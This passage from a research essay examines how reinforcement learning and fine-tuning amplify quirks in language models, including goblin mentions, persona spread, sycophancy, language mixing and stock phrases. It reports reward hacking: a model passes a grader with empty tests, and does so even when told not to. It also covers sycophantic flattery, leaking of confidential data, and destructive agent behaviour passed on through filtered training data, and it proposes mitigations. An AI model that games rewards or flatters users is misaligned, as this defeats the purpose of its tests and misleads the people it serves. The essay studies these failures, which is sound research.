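The proposed explanation is that all of a model's personas share a default one, so training under a prompt close to the default changes this shared part and the model's behaviour everywhere. To test this, the researchers restored the original model's activations in the fine-tuned models, one layer and one part of the input at a time. Restoring activations at the system prompt had the larger effect in models with narrow habits. In models with broad habits, the larger effect more often came from restoring them at the assistant header, the few tokens that mark the start of every reply. Because the header is the same under every prompt, a habit that depends on it can appear under any prompt.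 This fits the gradient account, in which prompts affect one another through the weights they share.

### What earlier training changes

Companies train models in stages, so the researchers also trained on goblins twice, first under the default prompt and then under a persona prompt. The table gives averages over three personas.

| Training | Goblins under the persona prompt | Goblins under other prompts |
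|---|---|---|
| Default prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Persona prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Default, then persona | 72.8% | 68.0% |

The earlier training cut narrowness from 63.5 to 4.8. Much of this drop is unsurprising, because training under the default prompt had already put goblins in almost half of the answers under other prompts. More interestingly, the second stage, persona training, then raised the rate under those prompts by another 21.6 points, whereas the same persona training on a model without the earlier training left it at 0.4%.

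Even this comparison is ambiguous. Going from 46.4% to 68.0% multiplies the odds by about 2.5. If the untouched model mentioned goblins in 0.16% of answers, going to 0.4% would also multiply the odds by about 2.5. The effect of the persona training might then have spread equally in both cases, with only the starting points differing.

Two further tests avoid part of this problem. In the first, training on goblins under the default prompt reduced the narrowness of later-learned sycophancy from 20.7 to 7.4, although the goblin examples did not teach sycophancy. In the second, the researchers trained the model to give its default responses to web text under the nerdy mentor prompt, which removed most of that prompt's distance from the default. Narrowness then fell from 26.0 to 5.6 for sycophancy and from 18.5 to about zero for reward hacking, but only from 61.9 to 51.3 for goblins. Distance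 from the default therefore explains much less of the narrowness for goblins than for the other two behaviours.

The chats from early 2025 suggest that some versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT already mentioned gremlins without a Nerdy prompt. If training history matters, the effects of rewarding a nerdy persona might spread more easily in such a model.

### Whether narrow goblins contradict OpenAI's finding

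OpenAI saw mentions of creatures rise by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. In the SFT experiments, models that learned to mention goblins under the first sentence of that prompt did so almost only when that sentence was present. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the SFT experiments measured the narrowness of the habit as a difference in percentage points, while OpenAI compared relative growth.

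The model trained only under a persona prompt mentioned goblins in 63.8% of answers under that prompt and 0.4% (one in 250) under others, so the odds differed by a factor of about 440. If the odds had differed by the same factor before training, with goblins in 1% of answers under the persona prompt and 0.0023% under others, training would have multiplied them by about 174 in both conditions. The narrowness, measured as the difference between the two rates after training, would still be over 63 points.

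If both rates had instead started at 0.01%, the odds would have grown about 17,600-fold under the persona prompt and 40-fold elsewhere, which is very different from OpenAI's finding. We would need the rates before training to tell which case is right. Equal growth is plausible for a prompt that already makes the model mention goblins, as the Nerdy one probably did, but less plausible for a merchant or angel prompt.

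The two findings also come from different kinds of training. The goblin models learned by SFT from examples that all contained a goblin, while OpenAI's models wrote their own responses under a reward that merely favoured mentions of creatures. That a habit stayed confined after SFT is therefore weak evidence that it would stay confined under RL.

### Spread under reinforcement learning

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* includes an RL experiment on reward hacking. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems, always with a system prompt describing an expert Python programmer. The grader ran a test function and accepted the answer if the function finished without an error. The model could define that function itself, so an empty test earned the same reward as a correct solution.

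Before training, the model never used this loophole. Afterwards, it cheated in 49.8% of answers under the programmer prompt, 41.8% with no system prompt and 54.7% under a helpful-assistant prompt. It even cheated in 53.6% of answers under a prompt that told it not to. The reward applied only under the programmer prompt, so this is clear evidence that behaviour learned through RL can spread to other prompts. However, every problem named the test function, so the cue for cheating was present under every system prompt. A question about a contract contains no similar cue for mentioning goblins. Cheating also earned the full reward, while a joke may increase the reward only very slightly.

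The researchers then tried to prevent the spread with what they call persona-preserving regularisation. An ordinary KL penalty applies under the training prompt, which is where the developer wants the model to change. Theirs applies under the default prompt:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}(\theta;s_{\text{train}})+w\,\mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_{\text{default}},x)\,\big\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid s_{\text{default}},x)\big)\Big].$$

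The first term is the usual loss under the training prompt $s_{\text{train}}$. The second term raises the loss when the current policy $\pi_\theta$ answers requests $x$ under the default prompt with different probabilities from the original model $\pi_0$. The weight $w$ was 0.05.

| Training | Cheating, range over four prompts | Correct under the programmer prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 38.0% |
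| Ordinary RL | 41.8–54.7% | 45.4% |
| With an ordinary KL penalty | 0% | 40.7% |
| With the penalty under the default prompt | 0–0.2% | 44.2% |

Both penalties stopped the cheating, but the new one seems to have kept more of the gain in accuracy. This advantage is uncertain because each figure is an average of three runs and the accuracy of ordinary RL had a standard deviation of 6.3 points.

Cheating disappeared even under the programmer prompt, where the new penalty did not apply. The researchers suggest that RL can reinforce an exploit only after the policy produces it by chance, and that the penalty made this less likely under every prompt. The penalty might work less well against a tic that the model already uses occasionally, because the model would not need to discover it first.

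In SFT, where the examples supply the trait, the penalty largely confined the habit to the training prompt. For Llama trained as a helpful assistant, the share of answers with goblins fell from 50.5% to 6.1% under other prompts but rose slightly, from 60.1% to 64.0%, under the training prompt. A developer could use the method without knowing in advance which tic a persona will produce, but it would preserve any tic the original model already had.

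### Asking for the trait during training

Another way to limit spread is to ask for the unwanted trait in the training prompt. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to maths problems that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model learns both habits. When they added the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" to every example, the model answered in English once they removed the prompt, but still often used capitals. In another test, half the examples were in Spanish and half in French. When they added the prompt only to the Spanish half, the model reliably answered in French.

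Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the trait less surprising, which reduces the pressure to change the model as a whole. In the simplest case, a yes-or-no choice with an adjustable log-odds, each SFT example that contains the trait raises the log-odds in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the trait's current probability. If a Spanish answer has a 1% chance without the prompt and a 99% chance with it, the prompt lowers $1-p$ from 0.99 to 0.01. The capital letters remain surprising, so the model still learns them.

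Several results support this explanation. Irrelevant prompts did not work, and neither did a placebo that resembled an effective prompt but never mentioned the unwanted behaviour. In another experiment, a small model learned to write in capitals as "Alice" and in Spanish as "Bob". Prompts that relied on these associations inoculated the model only after this training.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), a separate paper on the same method, compared different prompt wordings on four SFT tasks. Prompts that drew more of the trait from the model before fine-tuning generally worked better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. In the fifth, none of the prompts drew out the trait, so this measure could not predict which would work better.

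The Nerdy prompt asked for playful language but not for goblins, so it may have inoculated the model against only the playful part of the style that OpenAI was rewarding. When Wichers and colleagues trained a model on examples that both praised users and confirmed their answers, prompts asking for praise reduced the praise but mostly failed to reduce the sycophancy. Small changes in wording also matter. The prompt "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" instead of "Behave".

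RL gives another reason for doubt, because the policy must produce a trait before the reward can reinforce it. For the same yes-or-no choice, with an uplift of Δ, the expected push on the log-odds under plain gradient steps is

$$\Delta\,p(1-p).$$

At a rate of 0.1% the push is about 0.001Δ, and at 10% it is 0.09Δ. A persona prompt that raises the rate of goblins from 0.1% to 10% therefore makes the push about 90 times stronger, whereas in SFT it would make it slightly weaker. This calculation applies only to the rate under the training prompt, not to how much of the change carries over to other prompts. Still, it suggests that a persona prompt could speed up a tic that an inoculation prompt would hold back.

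Wichers and colleagues tested only SFT. The RL experiment in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* included a model inoculated by training under a prompt that described the loophole and encouraged its use. Under the four ordinary prompts, this model still cheated in 23.3–45.1% of answers, with large differences between runs. It cheated somewhat less than the model trained with ordinary RL, but far more than those trained with either KL penalty.

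A contained trait may also come back when a prompt resembles the training context. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model never gave a harmful or malicious answer to a user who was bored on a road trip, but it did so 8.7% of the time when the user was on a fishing trip. After inoculation, prompts similar in form to the inoculation prompt could also bring the bad behaviour back, even if they meant the opposite. The effect was usually weaker when the model had learned from its own responses, as it does in RL, but it did not disappear.

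A company that tests for goblins only under its default prompt could therefore miss them. The Codex prompt, which also asks for a lively character, may have been similar enough to the Nerdy prompt to bring out the habit in GPT-5.5.

### When later models learn from earlier ones

In OpenAI's account, the habit could also pass to a new model through SFT on an earlier model's responses. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested whether such copying strengthens a trait in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. They trained a model on examples of one of seven traits, including superstitious optimism and a mystical, gushing tone. They then had it answer new questions, trained a fresh copy of the original model on the answers, and repeated the process. Another language model scored how strongly each generation showed the trait.

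The traits mostly stayed level or faded. With enough examples, the mystical tone lasted at least 20 cycles without growing. When the models wrote free-form documents instead of answers, a trait grew by 15 points or more on a 100-point scale in only 12 of 270 runs. Growth was also sensitive to small changes. In one setting, optimism increased when the first model learned from 24 examples but faded when it learned from 26. The rare increases usually came with worse writing, and one of the optimistic models ended up producing almost only emojis.

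Preference training gave a different result. Roe and colleagues used DPO (direct preference optimisation), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. In each cycle, they treated the latest model's responses as preferred and the original model's as rejected. Traits grew reliably, and sometimes reached an extreme, when each cycle continued from the latest model, but they mostly did not grow when each cycle started again from the original.

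The theory of repeated training runs predicts this, because the KL penalty in the continued runs measured drift only from the latest model. The preferences pushed the trait upward, because the latest model showed more of it than the original did.

This supports the view that SFT on old rollouts could carry the goblins into GPT-5.5 but would probably not make them more common unless they were also rewarded or selected for. The evidence is indirect. Roe and colleagues studied broad attitudes and tones in models with at most 32 billion parameters, and a single favourite word might behave differently.

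### Traits that pass through filtered data

OpenAI could find the goblins in its SFT data by searching for the words. In subliminal learning, a trait passes between models through data that contain no visible sign of it. Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025, and Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the usual design:

1. A system prompt tells a teacher model that it loves cats.
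2. The teacher continues sequences of random numbers.
3. The researchers discard any output that contains anything but numbers and separators, keeping about 10,000 examples.
4. They fine-tune a student model on the numbers, without the prompt about cats.
5. They ask the student about its favourite animal, and it sometimes chooses a cat.

In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, the student picked up the teacher's trait only when the two models shared a base model or behaved very similarly. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, cite a proof from the same work that helps to explain why. If two models share a starting point, a small enough step towards imitating the teacher on any data cannot move the student away from the teacher on the teacher's own objective. Training the student on the teacher's numbers can therefore bring it closer to the teacher's animal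 preferences. The proof does not cover models with different starting points.

The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues found it only with LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on to the weights, and not when they trained all the weights. In one Qwen model, number training with the best size of add-on raised the share of answers naming a wolf from 8.9% to 50.4%. When they removed the system prompt that had accompanied the numbers, the share was only 12.9%.

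Vo and colleagues followed a preference for owls through ten generations of models. Each generation was a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on numbers its predecessor had generated. The original teachers mentioned owls in every test answer, the first generation in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth in 21.1%. The base model never mentioned them. Two of the three chains started from teachers chosen because most of their output passed the filter, so a typical chain might pass on the preference less well.

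With no system prompt, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, although its internal activations were still shifted in the same direction as the teachers'. Adding that shift to the unmodified base model, at the greatest strength tested, made it mention owls in an average of 18.9% of answers across the three chains. A model can therefore have a tendency that counting words in its answers does not detect.

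The goblins in GPT-5.5 can be explained without subliminal learning, because the model's SFT examples contained the words themselves. Subliminal learning is more relevant to whether filtering out those words was enough. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, Dixit (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 1,000 records of software tasks written by Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some steps were harmful, such as shutting down another program's process. In a standard test, the model leaked confidential information 4.6% of the time before training and 24.9% after. Removing every harmful step from the records before training only lowered the second figure to 24.6%.

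Gemini and Llama do not share a base model, so this kind of transfer is less restricted than transfer through numbers. The harmful intent may have left traces in the choice or order of the remaining steps, but Dixit did not identify any. The test also used only one prompt, and another might give a different result.

*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) likewise reports that a stricter filter did not help. A second model searched the 1,200 training records for destructive actions and removed one. The students' average rate of destructive behaviour was 41.8% with this filter and 35.5% without it. But one student's rate went from 8.8% to 27.8% when that single record was removed, so differences between runs could hide a real benefit. In the same study, a teacher that was destructive mainly after a trigger phrase did not pass this habit to its students. If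 style works the same way, a tic that stayed tied to the Nerdy prompt would be less likely to reach a new model through answers written without that prompt. However, the teacher had learned the habit only weakly, which may explain why the students did not pick it up.

Deleting creature words from the examples should remove the most direct way a model learns to mention goblins, but the remaining text could still teach the whimsical tone that produced them. Dixit's results suggest that replacing the examples may work better than editing them. The leak rate was 24.6% with cleaned-up records and 15.5% when Gemini wrote harmless records from the start. It was 11.0% when Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote them, so the choice of model also matters.

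## Other deployed systems that drifted under reward

OpenAI could trace the goblins to a reward because it had the outputs and scores from training. Developers have published much less about most other habits that users noticed. The best-documented cases are a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users and reasoning models that mixed languages. In both, training probably strengthened something the models already did fairly often, so neither is a case of a rare joke becoming conspicuous.

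### The flattering version of GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Three days later OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the harm, and the next day it began to restore the previous version.

OpenAI soon published two explanations. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, it wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) described what had changed in training. OpenAI trains ChatGPT with several weighted reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like a response. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how memory was used and included more recent data. Each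 change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI came to believe that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings sometimes favoured agreeable answers.

An invented example shows how a modest change in weights could have this effect. Suppose the main reward scores a flattering answer 0.5 points lower than a plain one, and the ratings signal scores it 1 point higher. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the total uplift for flattery is

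$$0.7\times(-0.5)+0.3\times 1=-0.05.$$

With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it is +0.1. If β is 0.05, the odds formula changes a base rate of 10% to about 4% with the first weights and 45% with the second. The two signals score flattery the same way in both cases, so the difference comes only from the weights.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published less evidence for it than it later did for the goblins. It did not report how often the model flattered users before and after the update, or how flattering answers scored compared with plain ones. Restoring the old version brought back more balanced responses, but this reversed every change at once, so it does not show that the ratings signal was responsible. OpenAI's first report describes user ratings as a regular part of its training, so the update may have increased their influence rather than introduced them.

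Sycophancy was not a new trait either, since OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of it in GPT-4o for some time. There is also no clear evidence that it spread from conversations where it was rewarded to ones where it wasn't. Users can rate a response in any kind of conversation, so a reward based on ratings, unlike the Nerdy reward, could favour flattery almost everywhere.

Several checks before release missed the problem. OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, but none of the ones it used for release decisions measured sycophancy. The company also ran an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares its performance with the old one's, and users seemed to like the new version. But the metrics for these tests include thumbs ratings, so if training had taught the model to win approval through flattery, the flattery would have looked like an improvement in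 the test. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' reactions, and later called that the wrong decision.

After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over problems with a model's personality. It also planned to let users choose from several default personalities. Nerdy was later one of the choices, so part of the response to sycophancy seems to have helped make the goblin problem possible.

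DeepSeek, the Chinese company that developed R1, limited a similar risk by using preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the model's final stage of RL, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Longer training on these rewards could lead to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without getting better at what the reward was meant to measure. In one run, the score from DeepSeek's helpfulness reward model kept rising while the model being trained got worse at programming contests.

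### Reasoning in two languages

DeepSeek had a different problem with R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, which sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single chain of thought even though its reward did not depend on the language of the reasoning. DeepSeek trained the model by applying RL directly to a base model, without SFT. The reward gave equal weight to reaching the correct answer and to enclosing the reasoning in the required tags.

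DeepSeek's settings allowed a lot of drift. The KL penalty's coefficient was only 0.001, and the company replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, or about 25 times over 10,400 steps. The penalty therefore did not measure the total distance from the base model.

To make R1 easier to read, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward:

$$r_{\text{language}}=\frac{\text{words of reasoning in the target language}}{\text{all words of reasoning}}.$$

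If 950 of 1,000 words are in the target language, this reward is 0.95. DeepSeek tested its effect on a model with 7 billion parameters. The language of the model's reasoning became less consistent during training without the reward, but consistency held steady with it. Adding the reward left maths scores about the same and lowered coding scores slightly. This is good evidence that the mixing grew during RL and that a reward can prevent it with little loss in performance. The test doesn't establish how much performance R1 lost, since R1 is almost a hundred times larger.

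It is less obvious why a reward for correct answers would encourage language mixing. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, gave models from successive training stages 500 maths problems in both Chinese and English. Qwen2.5-32B, a base model, switched languages in 14.8% of the Chinese problems, and the version with SFT and training on human preferences did so in 8.8%. QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from the same family trained with verifiable rewards, did so in 77.4%. People usually write and prefer answers in one language, so it makes sense that training on their examples and choices would reduce mixing and that rewarding only correctness would let it return.

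Some of the switches look useful. In Chinese reasoning, QwQ used the English word "undefined", which takes one token, while two Chinese equivalents take two tokens each and are more ambiguous. When Li and colleagues blocked English words in responses to the Chinese problems, accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points, but the same restriction improved accuracy on questions from the Chinese college entrance exam. The researchers then trained a small classifier to predict which switches would help, and using it to guide the model raised accuracy by 2.92 points. Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), who studied language mixing across 15 languages, also describe its effect on performance as debated.

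Blocking words while a model writes is harsher than training it to do without them, because the model has no chance to adapt. This may be why DeepSeek saw no clear drop in maths scores with its consistency reward.

Li and colleagues also tracked a 1.5-billion-parameter model through RL. On English problems, its share of mixed-language responses rose from 25% at the start to 86% at step 1,200 and 100% at step 1,800. Up to step 800, mixed-language responses scored higher on average than single-language ones, so GRPO would have reinforced mixing whether or not it caused the higher scores. At step 1,200 the single-language responses scored higher, but mixing still increased afterwards. That reversal may be noise. The reported percentages are all multiples of 1/64, which suggests samples of 64 responses, and in that case only nine responses at step 1,200 were in a single language.

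One result seems to contradict DeepSeek's account. On the Chinese problems, R1-Zero switched languages in 10.9% of cases and R1 in 27.1%, although only R1 had the consistency reward. Li and colleagues suggest this may be because they always took the model's most likely next token. The comparison also depends on the measure, since R1-Zero wrote 0.82% of its tokens in the other language and R1 only 0.38%. DeepSeek's reward depends on the share of words in the wrong language, not on the number of switches, so many short switches would reduce R1's reward very little.

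Language switching depended heavily on the prompt. QwQ-32B-Preview switched languages in only 0.6% of the English problems, which suggests that it preferred to reason in English. Switching may also have spread to other models through training examples. DeepSeek fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 800,000 examples, without RL. The fine-tuned model switched languages in 23.6% of the Chinese problems, close to the rate for R1. Without a figure for the original Llama, it is unclear how much of the switching came from those examples.

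### "Wait" and stranger words

R1-Zero also picked up the habit of writing "wait" during training. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the word was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. In one solution, the model wrote "Wait, wait. Wait." before going back over its algebra. Ten reflective words, including "wait", "mistake" and "check", became five to seven times as common as a group over the whole run.

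Longer responses may explain part of the increase. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens, and the average response became much longer. If the company counted total uses of a word rather than uses per thousand words, the counts would have risen even if the style had stayed the same. But length alone is unlikely to make a word common if it almost never appeared before.

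Like the goblins, "Wait" was rare at first, but there was a better reason for it to become common. It introduces a second look at the reasoning, which can turn a wrong answer into a correct one. "Hold on" would presumably introduce that second look just as well. Training on correct answers could therefore favour checking because it is useful, and make one particular word more common as a side effect.

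This conversational way of thinking aloud then appears in DeepSeek's SFT examples. In published samples, the reasoning for a maths problem and a programming task contains "wait", and the reasoning for a short comic poem begins with "Okay, I need to". Training on such examples can spread the style to tasks where no program checks the answer.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, reported that OpenAI's o3 model repeatedly used words such as "marinade" and "parted" in its reasoning where their ordinary meanings made no sense. Without o3's earlier checkpoints and rewards, outsiders can't tell how common these words were before RL or whether RL amplified them.

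Strange text in reasoning may not be limited to OpenAI's models. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* evaluates 14 models and reports that R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often produced nonsensical phrases and random words in their reasoning, then gave coherent final answers. Claude models' reasoning was more legible. Accuracy dropped sharply when a model could use only the legible parts of its reasoning, which suggests that the illegible parts helped. But when models answered the same question many times, the less legible attempts were about as accurate as the others. Critics have also questioned the evaluation, and some readers of these traces find only OpenAI's models truly strange.

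If "marinade" was rare before RL, it probably either helped or accompanied something that did, because a rare word that doesn't help should usually become rarer. Counting its uses at checkpoints during training would show when it began to spread, and removing it from otherwise unchanged reasoning would test whether it helped.

### Phrases that many models overuse

Users have also noticed stock phrases in ordinary answers and stories. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, measured these phrases across 67 models. They had models write stories from creative-writing prompts and calculated an over-use ratio for each word or phrase $p$:

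$$\rho(p)=\frac{f_{\text{model}}(p)}{f_{\text{human}}(p)},$$

where $f$ is how often it occurs in each body of text. In 2,000 stories by Google's Gemma-3-12B, the name "Elara" was 85,513 times as frequent as in human writing. "Shimmered" was 2,882 times as frequent. The researchers left out common words such as "against" when they counted phrases, so they recorded one cliché as "heart hammered ribs", with a ratio of 1,192.

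A word with a very large ratio can still be uncommon in a model's writing. If people wrote "Elara" once in 100 million words, a ratio of 85,513 would mean that the model wrote it about once in 1,200 words, or roughly once per story. The baseline for single words also came from general text, while the models were writing fiction. Human novelists presumably use "shimmered" and "stammered" more than journalists do, so some of the excess reflects the type of writing. The ratios for phrases are more reliable in this respect, because Paech and colleagues compared the models' phrases with those in Reddit stories and Project Gutenberg books, which are mostly older works.

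Models from different companies shared many of the habits. "Flickered" was among the 120 most overused words for 66 of the 67 models, and 46 had "voice barely whisper" among their 40 most overused three-word phrases. But models from the same family resembled one another more closely. One version of Mistral Small wrote "eyes never leaving" 102 times across 96 prompts.

These figures can't separate the effects of RL from those of SFT because Paech and colleagues compared finished models with human writing. A phrase might have come from stories in the pretraining text, from SFT examples that another model wrote, or from a reward that favoured dramatic prose. To identify which stage produced it, researchers would need to give the same prompts to one model after pretraining, after SFT and after RL. Paech and colleagues cite earlier work in which RL from human feedback made responses less varied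 than SFT alone, but that result does not show where a particular phrase came from.

They had more success in removing the phrases. Their sampler, a program that controls how a model picks each token, lets the model write until a listed phrase appears. It then returns to the first token of the phrase, lowers that token's probability and tries again. This removed every listed phrase, but with long lists it cut writing speed by 69–96%.

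They also trained the model to avoid these phrases. After "Once upon a time, Princess", for example, the training lowers the score of "Elara" and raises those of "Nadia" and "Freya". Additional terms in the loss keep the scores of other tokens close to their original values. In Gemma, this removed 83–92% of the listed phrases, and GPT-5 rated writing quality between 67.3 and 68.9, compared with 67.8 for the original model. Training with DPO on the same choices removed 81–82% of the phrases and lowered quality to between 54.6 and 63.0.

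This success is weak evidence about the origin of the phrases, since the method would work whether they came from pretraining or from a reward. But it suggests that the method is a better remedy for a known tic than a standing instruction like OpenAI's ban on goblins in Codex. Paech and colleagues warn that telling a model to avoid certain words has limited effect and can backfire. Banning some phrases can also lead the model to overuse others, so their software rebuilds its list after the first round of bans to include them.

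### When the cause is not a reward

A sudden change in a deployed model's behaviour may come from its prompt rather than its training. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised modification of the chatbot's prompt. A company can change a prompt for every user within minutes, without changing the model's weights. Researchers with access to both the model and the prompt can separate the two causes by running the model with and without the prompt.

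The swearing in ChatGPT that TechRadar described in August 2026 could likewise have come from a new model version, a changed prompt or the tone of earlier chats. Researchers could compare how often the old and new versions swear in response to the same prompts, excluding prompts in which the user swore first. To link any increase to a reward, they would also need scores or checkpoints from training.

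### Rare habits and common tendencies

An older failure helps distinguish a stylistic habit from a trick for earning reward. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that OpenAI trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared, instead of finishing the race. It repeatedly caught fire and crashed into other boats, yet scored 20% higher on average than human players.

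The agent earned its points by circling, so its score would have collapsed if it had stopped. A model that left the goblin out of an otherwise good answer would probably lose only a little reward. Flattery falls somewhere in between, because agreement can be a large part of why users give a thumbs-up.

The table compares the habits of the deployed models.

| Habit | What developers rewarded | How common before | Link to reward | Where it appeared | Remedy |
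|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goblins in GPT-5 models | A playful persona | Occasional | Higher scores for creature words | Also outside the persona | New prompts, rewards and data |
| Flattery in GPT-4o | User ratings, among other signals | A known risk; no rate published | OpenAI's early assessment | Ordinary chats | Return to the old version |
| Language mixing in R1-Zero and QwQ | Correct answers | 15% of Chinese problems in one base model | Growth during RL in two small models | Reasoning, mostly on Chinese prompts | Language-consistency reward |
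| "Wait" in R1-Zero | Correct answers | Nearly absent | Growth during RL | Reasoning, then SFT examples | None; DeepSeek welcomed it |
| Odd words in o3 | Not published | Unknown | Not shown | Reasoning | None known |
| Stock phrases in 67 models | Varied | Unknown | Not shown | Fiction | Sampler or targeted training |

The flattery and the language mixing look like broad tendencies that reward strengthened. Both were already familiar, and both could raise the reward in many situations, flattery through approval and language mixing through correct answers. "Wait" is closer to a weak trait that became prominent, although it came with useful checking. The goblins remain the clearest example of a rare and useless detail becoming conspicuous, though they did not appear in most of ChatGPT's answers. The odd words in o3 and the stock phrases may be similar cases, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell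 without a base rate.

A habit's final frequency is a poor guide to how strongly a reward favoured it, because it also depends on how common the habit was to begin with. Language mixing rose from 14.8% in the Qwen base model to 77.4% in QwQ-32B-Preview, which multiplied its odds by about 20. The same multiplier would take a joke from 0.1% of answers to only about 2%. But users may notice a mention of a goblin in one answer out of 50 sooner than they notice that most answers have become a little more agreeable.

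## Whose traits are amplified

OpenAI's staff wrote the Nerdy prompt and designed the reward that favoured goblins, but nobody has published evidence that the goblins were the staff's own joke. The models almost certainly learned the word from ordinary English, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whose taste, if anyone's, led the reward to favour it.

### The word and the preference for it

The odds formula shows why the origin of a trait can have two parts. Taking logarithms gives

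$$\log\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}=\log\frac{p}{1-p}+\frac{\Delta}{\beta}.$$

The first term on the right is how readily the model showed the trait before RL, which depends on its pretraining text and SFT examples. The second is how strongly the reward favours the trait. That preference could come from whoever wrote the prompt or rubric, from raters or users, or from a language model acting as judge.

The two parts can have different sources. Developers who never mention goblins might still enjoy an answer that does, and score it higher. The strong version of the claim that the trait came from developers requires that they joke about goblins more than other people do, and that this habit reached the model through one of the two terms.

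### The case for the developers

Someone at OpenAI decided what a nerd should sound like, and the company built a reward to match. Creature words also suit programmers, who often blame gremlins for faults they can't explain. andreea's *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, a blog post about OpenAI's report, gives "cache gremlin" and "parser gremlin" as examples. Goblins are stock enemies in fantasy games, which are popular with programmers. In its report, OpenAI jokes that Codex is "quite nerdy".

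This is enough for the weak reading, on which the developers only made choices that happened to favour the trait. For the strong reading, we would need to know how often staff talked about goblins before their models did, and OpenAI has published no such count. The part of the Nerdy prompt that OpenAI quotes contains no creature words, so it could have passed on a taste for whimsy but not the word "goblin". OpenAI also says it rewarded creature metaphors "unknowingly", which rules out a deliberate choice, but staff could still have favoured the joke without noticing.

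Employees quickly noticed the goblins in GPT-5.5 and found them odd, but the habit could still have come from the staff. Amplification would make a habit look odd even to the people it came from, because the model would use it far more often than they do.

### An old name for faults in machines

The words "goblin" and "gremlin" are much older than language models. According to andreea, "goblin" comes from the Greek *kobalos*, a rogue, by way of medieval Latin and Old French. "Gremlin" began as Royal Air Force slang in the 1920s, when airmen blamed gremlins for unexplained faults in their aircraft, and Roald Dahl later made the word popular. In 2022, after a public vote, Oxford University Press named "goblin mode", meaning unapologetically lazy or messy behaviour, its word of the year.

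Both kinds of joke that the models made, about hidden faults in machines and about endearing messes, therefore already existed in general English. Even if OpenAI's engineers said "gremlin" constantly, that would be weak evidence that the models got it from them, because mechanics, gamers and many people online say it too.

OpenAI argues against a broad internet trend as the explanation because mentions of goblins clustered under the Nerdy personality. This clustering shows where the prompt and the reward acted, but not where the word came from. If a company rewarded a pirate persona, "matey" would cluster in that persona's answers even if the model had learned the word from novels and films and nobody at the company had ever used it. As andreea notes, internet culture can supply the vocabulary while the reward makes the model use it more.

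An easy test would be to give the Nerdy prompt to models from other companies. If they also mentioned goblins more often than under an equally playful prompt about, say, gardening, the link between nerds and goblins would probably come from text that all the companies train on. The experiments in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* don't test this, because the researchers planted the goblins themselves.

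### Users' tastes

The amplified traits may also come from users. OpenAI has used their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, and people who chose the Nerdy personality presumably enjoyed that sort of humour. However, the audit of scores pointed to the reward designed for the persona, and OpenAI doesn't say whether users' ratings contributed. Some users complained about the overfamiliar tone, but they may not be typical.

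A model can also influence its users, who may pick up its jokes and repeat them in their own messages, as andreea suggests. If a developer later trained a model on those messages, the jokes would seem to have come from the users.

### What tuning did to "delve"

Among language models' tics, researchers have most closely studied the source of "delve" and other words that ChatGPT made conspicuous in scientific writing. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, searched 26.7 million abstracts in PubMed, a database of biomedical research, for words that had become much more common between 2020 and 2024 for no obvious reason, which excluded words like "omicron". They then had ChatGPT-3.5 write about 10,000 abstracts and kept the words that it used significantly more often than human authors did. This left 21 words, including "delves", "intricate" and "underscores".

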